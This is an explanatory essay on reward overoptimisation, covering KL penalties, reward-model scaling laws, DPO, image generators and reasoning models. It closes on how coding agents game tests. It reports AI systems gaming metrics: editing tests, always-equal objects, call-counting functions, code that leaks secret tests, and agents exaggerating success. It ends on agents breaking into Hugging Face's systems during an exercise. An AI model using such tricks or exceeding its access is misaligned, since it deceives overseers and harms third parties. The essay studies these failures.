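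In the same project, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but with both reversed, the model optimised for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. Because the instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote only that kind of text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

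This was arguably a worse failure than the gibberish, because the text was fluent and offensive. A KL penalty discourages text that the original model would rarely write, but it does not correct a reward that favours the wrong kind of ordinary text.

### Summaries that get better and then worse

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured the decline with human judges. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model based on people's choices between pairs of summaries. They then varied the strength of the KL penalty and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with those the original posters wrote.

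Light optimisation improved the summaries. With weaker penalties the reward model predicted further improvement, but the labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

The paper prints samples from a policy at a KL divergence of about 250 nats. For a post complaining that a landlord had not repaired a fridge for a month, the summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and went on to swearing and a misspelt plea for help. Summaries of posts about gymnastics, a work password and old scars followed almost the same template. Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, so they were less useless than the gibberish about things flowing easily.

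The same method worked well when the researchers stopped at a moderate distance from the starting model. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained against a later reward model, to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries.

Even the later reward models had a measurable bias towards length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the largest reward model scored the shorter version higher only about two times in three, while other people preferred it about three times in four. This bias does little harm when candidates have similar lengths, but training can raise the reward by making every summary longer.

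The researchers also tested ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with labellers 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback. That model had not been trained on ROUGE, so a metric can stop being informative simply because the outputs have improved beyond the range where it worked.

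### A formula for the rise and fall

Measuring the whole curve precisely with human ratings is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

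Nearly all of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. The gold reward followed the formula

R = d × (α − β × log d), where d = √KL.

KL is the divergence of the trained policy from its starting point, log is the natural logarithm, and R is zero at the start. α and β are constants fitted to the data, so this β is not the coefficient of a KL penalty. A larger β makes the gold reward peak earlier and fall faster.

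Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 250 | 15.8 | −1.6 |

The gold reward peaks at 1.8 near a KL of 20. Beyond a KL of about 148, the policy is worse than it was before training. Under this formula, the break-even KL is e², or about 7.4, times the KL at the peak, whatever the values of α and β.

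Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaks after 1,000 steps would therefore be back at its starting reward by about step 2,700. The formula is less reliable at the very start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The researchers also studied best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. This changes nothing in the model itself. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold reward follows a different formula:

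R = d × (α − β × d).

With best-of-n, the break-even point comes at four times the KL of the peak, but KL grows very slowly with n, the number of answers sampled. If the peak is at 6 nats, or about 1,100 answers, the break-even point is at 24 nats, or about 72 billion answers. Best-of-n can overoptimise, but generating answers usually takes too much compute for it to go as far as reinforcement learning can.

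The researchers chose this second formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n cannot be compared by KL alone, because reinforcement learning used far more KL to reach the same gold reward. When the researchers compared them by proxy score instead, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting quality, and a small, well-aimed change can affect quality a great deal. A KL of 20 therefore does not indicate the same danger in every system.

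Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because training moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. As in the earlier selection model, heavy-tailed error could also cause a fall, but normally distributed error could not.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. In the reinforcement learning runs, α could stay the same for every proxy size, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. In the example above, cutting β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to about 106 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. A modest improvement in the proxy can therefore allow much more optimisation before the decline begins.

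Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it.

The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL. In Pan and colleagues' traffic experiments, by contrast, larger networks learned to block the ramp. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes and warn that their models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, so their result is weak evidence that more capable policies are safe.

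KL penalties of different strengths raised the proxy reward at any given KL but left the gold reward unchanged, so the gap between the two widened. The penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, which had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. The researchers caution that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

Stopping at the right distance from the reference policy can still be very valuable. In the language-model experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, the unpenalised policy fell far below its reference, while the penalised one finished slightly above it. If a penalty only limits how far a policy moves from its reference, an unpenalised run could have done just as well if stopped at its peak, but someone would have had to recognise that peak without access to the true reward.

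Collecting new preference labels during training may help more than a penalty. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a run into k equal stages, and training a new reward model before each one, would raise the final gold reward by β × d × log k. In the example, four stages would raise the gold reward at a KL of 20 from 1.8 to about 4.3. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each stage add up. The researchers did not test the prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

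### Removing the reward model does not remove the problem

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which β is the reward subtracted per nat of divergence. It treats β × log(π/π_ref) as the reward for an answer and trains the policy to give preferred answers higher rewards than rejected ones. The policy learns from a fixed set of comparisons and generates no answers during training. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference.

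In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summarisation task. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. They measured how often GPT-4, a larger language model, judged each model's summary to be better than the one in the dataset.

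With all three methods, performance rose and then fell. The runs with the most freedom to move away from the reference model peaked after only a quarter of the training data and got worse before completing one pass through it. The smallest models moved furthest from the reference and began to decline almost immediately. The largest model declined less, and with IPO it declined little or not at all.

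Larger models did better here than in the traffic experiments, perhaps because the policy is also its own reward model. Adding parameters improves both the proxy and the policy, whereas Pan and colleagues enlarged the policy but left the flawed proxy unchanged.

The decline has a different cause from the one in ordinary reinforcement learning, because DPO never uses a reward model to score unfamiliar answers. Rafailov and colleagues trace it to the small number of answers that appear in the comparisons. Suppose there are three possible answers, and people have compared only the first two, preferring each once. Any policy that treats those two equally satisfies the training objective equally well, whether it gives each of them half of the probability or gives almost all of it to the third answer, which nobody has judged.

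In a small artificial environment, the researchers confirmed that all three methods can shift substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Real language models have far more such sequences than the three-answer example, because any collection of comparisons covers only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

The decline was hard to detect from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at identifying the preferred answer was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the decline, so training also exploited other errors.

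Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these results well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. Formulas that give similar values over the measured range can give very different ones beyond it, so the predicted losses at very high KL are uncertain.

### Does the true reward fall or only level off?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on what training can gain from a given number of comparisons. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

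√min(log M, K).

The result comes from a simple model of selection. Every possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and for each prompt a random fraction p of the answers is relevant. The policy's only information about the rewards comes from the comparisons.

Two limits apply. A budget of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K), about as much as choosing the best of e^K answers. M comparisons can mention at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The policy has no information about the others, so it cannot do better than pick the best of those 2pM. The maximum gain is therefore

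σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the data support a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and a KL budget above 6.4 nats cannot raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.2. The KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

This limit levels off, while the formula of Gao and colleagues eventually falls below zero. The two results are compatible because Aouad and colleagues describe what a policy can achieve with a well-chosen proxy. In their proof, the proxy scores each answer at its expected true reward given the comparisons, so an answer that nobody has compared gets an average score. Any policy's expected true reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so optimising the proxy further cannot lower it.

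A neural reward model offers no such guarantee. It extrapolates from the answers it was trained on and scores some unfamiliar answers far too highly. Training then moves towards those answers, and the true reward can fall. A fall is a sign of bad extrapolation, because a shortage of information alone would only make the gain in true reward level off.

Aouad and colleagues tested their law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward. It fit clearly better than M or √M, but only slightly better than log M, which explained 99.0%. The evidence for √log M over log M was stronger with the larger proxies.

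The experiments support the slow growth with data but show little about the decline. The researchers recorded only the highest gold reward reached at any number of answers, so the measurements leave out whatever happened after the peak. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning. The largest selection corresponds to about 8 nats, far less than the 250 nats at which Stiennon and colleagues obtained the misspelt summaries.

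The evidence suggests that true reward really does fall when policies are trained well past the peak. Stiennon and colleagues found this using human labellers, Gao and colleagues using a gold reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues using GPT-4. The size of the fall is less clear, because each of these measures can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues point out that a gold model's errors may resemble those of its proxies, in which case the measured fall would be smaller than the real one.

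Human labels can also hide a failure. In a second experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, models trained with a KL penalty summarised articles mostly by copying whole sentences. Labellers preferred these extracts to human-written summaries 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. The researchers suspected that labellers rewarded copying because it let them check accuracy quickly. A curve based on those labels would have shown success, although the researchers wanted models that summarise in their own words. Flattery learned from user ratings is a related problem.

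### Image models lose quality or variety

Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. Reinforcement learning can treat each step as an action and reward the finished picture. *Flow-GRPO*, a paper from 2025, applied this approach to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One reward used an object detector to check whether a picture contained the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Another checked whether requested words appeared correctly. A third came from PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures.

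Training raised accuracy on the object test from 63% to 95% and on the text test from 59% to 92%. On both tasks, the model could reach similar accuracy without a KL penalty, but the pictures looked noticeably worse. With PickScore, training without the penalty mainly reduced variety, and different random starting points led to nearly identical pictures in a single style. A suitable penalty largely preserved quality and variety at almost the same reward, though training took longer.

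This result is compatible with the finding that a KL penalty brings no benefit at a given KL, because *Flow-GRPO* compares models at a similar proxy reward instead. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a penalised policy reached the same proxy reward at a lower KL, so past the peak in gold reward, its gold reward would also have been higher. Both results are consistent with a penalty that helps a policy earn proxy reward while staying closer to its starting point.

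The loss of variety matches the collapse that Korbak and colleagues predict even for a perfect reward, so it needs its own measurement.

*GRPO-Guard*, another paper from 2025, shows how clipping, the limit on each update described earlier for PPO, can fail in image models. The probability ratios were too low on average and varied between denoising steps, so changes that raised the reward often did not reach the limit and were not clipped. The proxy reward kept rising while image quality and the match to the prompt got worse. Correcting the ratios greatly reduced the decline without a strong KL penalty.

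*GARDO*, also from 2025, agrees that a penalty protects quality and variety but argues against applying it equally to every picture. The original model is usually far from the best possible one, so penalising every departure from it slows learning and discourages new kinds of good pictures. The method penalises only pictures whose reward is especially uncertain, and it periodically replaces the reference model with a more recent version of the model being trained. It also gives extra reward to good pictures that differ from others generated for the same prompt, because a KL penalty alone does not encourage more variety than the reference model already has.

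## Why can reasoning models be trained without a KL penalty?

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to solve mathematics problems without a KL penalty, and the models still improved. This seems to contradict the earlier results, in which strong optimisation eventually made summaries worse. The groups used verifiable rewards, usually calculated by comparing the model's final answer with a known correct one.

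### Two recipes without the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes how researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and training makes the better answers more likely. An answer scores 1 if it matches the known answer and −1 otherwise. The researchers avoided reward models because policies tend to exploit them. They also rewrote the problems so that every answer is a whole number, which a program can check reliably. For example, if the original answer is 11 − 2√6, the new problem is to write the answer as k − m√n and find k + m + n, which is 19.

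On AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from almost zero to 50%. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had reached 47% from the same base model with twice as many training steps.

DAPO modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm whose standard form includes a KL penalty. The researchers removed the penalty because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. They did not test the effect of this removal separately. Their breakdown of the gains starts with plain GRPO at 30% and adds five other changes to reach 50%.

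*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without a KL penalty. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training without the penalty was the most stable and produced the highest average score on three benchmarks. The paper shows this result as learning curves and does not state the size of the gap. The researchers also report that the penalty slowed training and used up computing power.

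Their largest model used the same 32-billion-parameter base as DAPO's. After 1,200 steps of PPO without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, it scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 55.1% to 74.4%, so there was no sign that training on mathematics and logic had damaged its other abilities.

### A recipe that kept the penalty

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) keeps the KL penalty but changes the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that the penalty keeps the model's choices varied and stops it from fitting spurious reward signals. With a fixed reference, however, the penalty came to dominate the objective and the updates shrank. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says that training typically stalls this way after a few hundred steps. ProRL therefore periodically replaces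 the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarts the optimiser, so the model can move far from its starting point in stages.

Recipes with a KL penalty can differ little from recipes without one. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used a penalty coefficient of β = 0.001 for its reasoning model R1. At that strength, always choosing an option that the reference model chooses 1% of the time reduces the reward by 0.0046 points. If a correct answer earns one point, a penalty this small hardly affects which behaviour is optimal.

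### Is a checked answer simply a better metric?

The lack of a penalty did not by itself cause the earlier declines. Gao and colleagues also ran most of their experiments without one, and they attributed the fall in gold reward to the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers. Checking a model's answer against a known one leaves far fewer errors to exploit. This is closer to Go, where a program trained on an exact metric did better when it wasn't pulled towards human play.

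Part of this accuracy comes from choosing suitable tasks. Hu and colleagues left out proofs and multiple-choice questions because their program could not evaluate them reliably. Even so, a matching answer does not prove that the reasoning was sound, and in programming tasks a model can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines training on the same task with a majority vote in place of the known answers. The model answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. This is a plausible proxy because a capable model's most common answer is often right. Accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. Eventually the model gave the same final answer to whole batches of different questions.

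A model that answers "7" to every question earns the maximum reward when the reward is based on voting among its own answers, because they all agree. If the reward were based on known correct answers, the model would earn it only on questions whose answer is 7.

The table gives average scores, in per cent, across nine benchmarks. For runs that later collapsed, it uses the best version saved during training, so it leaves out their worst scores.

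| Model | Before training | Known answers | Majority vote | Masked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.0 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.0 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 43.3 |

The last column shows the remedy that Ye and colleagues propose. It still rewards agreement, but training adjusts only the reasoning, not the words of the final answer, so the model can't raise its reward just by making one answer more likely. The model also compares pairs of its own solutions to refine the vote. Training with this method did not collapse, but the metric is still a proxy, and a mistake that the model makes consistently would still earn a reward.

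### How much does the starting point help?

A second explanation is that training can reinforce only what the model produces, and a good pretrained model rarely produces nonsense. Hu and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 128 questions at each step, or nearly ten million answers over the whole run. If the model's output probabilities stayed fixed, an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per answer would appear about ten times in that run, while one with a one-in-a-billion chance would have about a 1% chance of appearing at all.

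But the model's behaviour does change during training, and behaviour that is very rare at first can gradually become common. The models that produced the gibberish and the carbon chains also had sensible starting points, but these did not make up for a bad metric.

Clipping explains less, since it does not limit the total drift over many updates. *DAPO* even lets an action's probability grow by up to 28% instead of 20%, so that rare words can become common faster. Hu and colleagues' training was stable even though clipping had no effect. They made only one policy update per batch, so the old and new policies were identical when the algorithm calculated the update.

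The fourth explanation concerns which solutions reinforcement learning finds. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. At similar performance on a new task, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less of what they could do before. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from the base model, measured by KL divergence on the new task. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting.

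Suppose a model solves a geometry problem with coordinates 30% of the time and with a classical proof 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 60% of the time. The closest policy that is always right uses coordinates 75% of the time and the classical proof 25% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original model is 0.9 nats. Supervised training on classical proofs alone could take the model to 2.3 nats. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so it tends to strengthen methods the model already uses.

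The tendency to find nearby solutions is compatible with DAPO's claim that reasoning models move far from their starting point, because the nearest good solution to a hard task may still be far away. This tendency offers limited protection against a wrong metric, because it favours cheating when cheating is the nearest way to earn the reward.

Participants in an online discussion disagreed about how much staying close to a good base model protects against reward hacking. One observed that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found bizarre solutions, while language models seem to do so less often, and asked whether scale, imitation of people or the training objective was responsible. On the view that closeness helps, a system that has learned to carry people out of a burning building will not blow the building up to get them out faster, unless something similar worked in the past. Another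 participant replied that a KL penalty mainly keeps sentences natural and would not prevent a model from writing fluent paragraphs that lead up to blatant cheating.

A KL penalty strong enough to prevent gibberish may do little to prevent a bad plan that the base model already follows occasionally. If the base model would cheat on 1% of attempts, a trained model that always cheats diverges from it by 4.6 nats, however serious the consequences. If the trained model instead writes a thousand-word answer in which each word is twice as likely as under the base model, the divergence is about 690 nats.

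### Losing variety with a correct metric

A model can also lose useful methods when the metric is right. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the objective itself. The size of an outcome's update is its probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Among equally good outcomes, the one the model already produces most often therefore gains probability fastest.

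In the geometry example, both methods earn 1 point and the average reward is 0.4, so both have an advantage of 0.6. The update is 0.18 for coordinates but 0.06 for the classical proof. If training follows this rule exactly, by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, the model uses coordinates about 95% of the time and the classical proof about 4%. Its KL divergence from the base model is about 1.0 nats, close to the minimum of 0.9 for a policy that is always right, so a small KL divergence does not guarantee that a model keeps its less common methods.

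Sinha and colleagues describe this narrowing as inevitable even when rewards are equal. That is slightly overstated, because if every outcome earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and nothing would change. Their remedy divides each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group of samples. In a small grid with several equally good goals, ordinary GRPO settled mostly on one despite an entropy bonus, while the modified version found them all.

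A model's narrowing to one way of solving a problem matters when the methods it abandoned would have solved other problems. Huang, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO and found that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose and then fell, while the reward on the training problems kept rising. Both scores used the same check for correct answers. The researchers therefore distinguish this decline from reward hacking, and attribute it to shortcuts that work on the training problems but not on new ones. In a broader sense, though, the score on a fixed set of problems is still a proxy for reasoning ability.

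They then restarted training from the best version, with a KL penalty towards it. Penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A penalty of 1.0 prevented it, but the model stopped improving.

One reason is that the usual KL penalty does little to discourage a policy from abandoning a method. Suppose the reference uses coordinates 75% of the time and the classical proof 25%. A policy that uses the classical proof only once in a million attempts has a KL divergence of 0.29 nats from the reference. The divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy, is 2.9 nats. In the experiments, stronger penalties greatly reduced the first divergence but had much less effect on the second.

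The researchers' proposed remedy, ARMOR, adds a correct answer from the reference model to every group of samples, so that training keeps reinforcing the older methods. It also adjusts the size of updates according to the reference model. With ARMOR, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 37.1% to 43.0% for one model and from 37.0% to 48.1% for a second. The researchers also used AIME 2024 to choose which version to report, so AIME 2025 is a fairer test. On that test, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 18.1% for the first model and from 28.1% to 34.5% for the second.

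*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a more abrupt failure, in which accuracy dropped in two model families after a long period of apparently successful training. This happened with GRPO, DAPO and a related algorithm, and also with two versions of GRPO that penalised divergence from a reference.

The paper groups answers into strategies according to whether training tends to strengthen or weaken them together, and these groups largely match recognisable solution methods. It proves that training concentrates probability on a single strategy for each question, and that a model needs some minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate. The researchers argue that accuracy drops sharply when training leaves the model with fewer strategies than this minimum.

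They also prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot always prevent the concentration. As in the ramp example, the reference loses its influence once β is small compared with the difference in reward. At β = 0.01, if two strategies are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1 points, the optimal policy uses the higher-reward one about 22,000 times as often.

The theorems describe a simplified model of training, and the researchers accept that some runs will not collapse. Open-Reasoner-Zero reported no collapse in 1,200 steps, although it used PPO, which the theorem on concentration does not cover. In practice, keeping several strategies in use has helped. Huang, Xu and Li prompted their models with different solution strategies during training and balanced progress between them. This improved results over the other methods by up to 13.4 percentage points in one model family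 and 11.5 in the second.

### When a penalty acts too late

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related loss, in which the best answer itself becomes rare. Its measure of a model's coverage is the average number of samples the model needs to produce an optimal answer. In one problem the paper constructs, the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six, so sampling 26 answers and keeping the best would find it more than 99% of the time. But training with REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which PPO and GRPO descend, makes the best answer exponentially rare before its probability recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout.

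This again happens because common answers receive larger updates. Suppose the best answer earns 1 point and has a probability of 20%, a decent answer earns 0.9 and has a probability of 50%, and thousands of wrong answers earn 0 and share the remaining 30%. The average reward is 0.65. Each answer's update is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 for the best answer and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for the decent one. The decent answer therefore becomes more likely relative to the best one, even though the average reward rises.

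A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the optimum, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back strongly only after the best answer is already exponentially rare.

The construction depends on partial credit. If every answer to a single question earns either 1 or 0, the average reward equals the probability of a correct answer, so reward cannot rise while accuracy falls. When many questions share one network, progress on some could still reduce accuracy on others, but this theorem does not model that.

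Resetting the reference allows the penalty to be strong without holding the model back permanently. Each stage makes a small improvement near the current policy, and the improvements add up. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets avoid the collapse. In the constructed problem, the number of training steps needed to get within ε of the best possible reward grows at most roughly as 1/ε³ with resets, but exponentially in 1/√ε without them. The guarantee covers a simplified model that learns only weights on fixed features.

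Experiments also support resetting the reference. In *ARMOR*, replacing the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave higher accuracy than keeping it fixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that, with learned rewards, resets produced a higher gold reward than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time.

Resets do not limit how far the policy can eventually go, so with enough stages it can still reach whatever the reward model overrates most. If training solves each stage fully, n stages with a penalty of β lead to the same policy as a single stage with a penalty of β/n. With β = 1 and ten stages, a ramp controller trained on the flawed reward from the earlier example would stop its cars 99.6% of the time, the same as with a fixed reference and β = 0.1. The weakening penalty in the learned-reward experiment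 had the same theoretical end point as the resets, so the advantage of resets came from the path training took. The researchers suggest that each new reference keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already worked well.

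## Can designers foresee how a metric will be gamed?

A verifiable reward leaves fewer errors to exploit, but the check behind it covers only what its designer thought of. Designers tried to anticipate reward hacking in simulated robots and game-playing programs, and they now face the same problem with language-model agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and writing code.

### What the designers had expected

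*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) draws on a collection of about 60 cases in which a system satisfied the wording of its objective without achieving the intended result. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick, expecting that face to be high only if the brick was on top of the blue one. The arm turned the red brick upside down instead.

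Another case is the boat-racing game Coast Runners, where the designers wanted the boat to finish quickly. They also gave points for hitting targets along the course, expecting a boat that collected targets to be on its way to the finish. Instead, the boat circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly. Suppose a finished race earns 30 points in total, while circling earns 3 points every 10 seconds. Circling then scores more in any run longer than 100 seconds.

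Bonuses of this kind are safe if they are potential-based, meaning that each equals the change in some measure of progress, with later progress discounted in the same way as later rewards. Without discounting, a boat that circles back loses on the return whatever it gained on the way out. The designers could have used this known result to avoid the failure, but only if they had recognised that their bonus was not potential-based.

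In a third case, people watched a simulated hand and judged whether it had grasped an object. The designers expected them to recognise a grasp. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen.

All three expectations hold for ordinary behaviour, and each failure is easy to understand afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues list what the Lego reward should have included, such as a requirement that the top face be above the bottom one. They also describe a simulated robot that exploited a bug to slide along the ground with its legs hooked together. In their view, the designers' false assumption about the simulator matters more than the bug. A real traffic system could fail the same way if its designers assumed that the road network's software had no security holes. The researchers could foresee a type of failure years in advance, but not where it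 would happen or what it would look like.

Some failures would be hard to list in advance. Rogero (2026) describes one in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI built a reward model to give its assistant a "nerdy" personality, but the reward model scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it mentioned such creatures more often, and so did further models that OpenAI trained on their answers.

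### How often do coding agents cheat?

Coding agents are usually scored on whether their code passes a set of tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents game this metric, using tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In one task, the agent writes a function that counts certain numbers between 10 and 20. The correct count is 2, but the researchers changed the test so that only 3 passes. An agent that passes must have departed from the written instructions, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

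Researchers made two versions of each of 103 short programming problems and 349 tasks from real software projects. One version had a single wrong test, and the other had two tests that contradicted each other. The instructions told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, cheated on 76% of the software projects with a wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the short problems with a wrong test, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, possibly because shortcuts are also harder to find in complicated programs.

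These rates don't show how often agents cheat when an honest solution exists. Some passes may also be misunderstandings, because an agent can take a wrong test as a correction to the instructions. That explanation is less plausible for contradictory tests, though, and GPT-5 still passed more than half of them.

The methods of cheating are better evidence about foresight than the rates are. On the contradictory tests, Anthropic's Claude models and the open model Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of their cheating attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 also edited tests, but they used three other methods as well: objects that compare as equal to any value, functions that count their own calls so they can return a different answer to the same question the second time, and code that recognises a particular test. The designers foresaw that models might modify the tests and prohibited it, but their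 rule doesn't cover these three methods.

Agents also cheat on tasks that have honest solutions. Rogero describes an audit in which Cursor, a company that makes programming software, used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Rogero also cites a study in which the research group Transluce examined records of people using coding agents for real work. Transluce found agents exaggerating their success or weakening the checks on their work, and rated this behaviour severe in nearly 2% of the sessions.

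It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Cursor found the same general trend, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On a third benchmark in Rogero's review, more capable models cheated less. Differences in how developers train their models could easily hide an effect of capability. There is more consistent evidence that exploits have become more sophisticated, since recent ones involve more steps than earlier ones.

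### When cheating spoils the measurement

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person, in hours, when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

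| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success treats the ability to find a flaw in the test as the ability to do the work. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

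Other benchmark scores and the long-term trend still led METR to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. But the episode shows that gaming can damage the information developers need to decide how much freedom to give a model. Such evaluations also depend on developers' cooperation. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

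### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 security exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to use a specified weakness in a practice program to retrieve secret data called the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some were unintentionally impossible.

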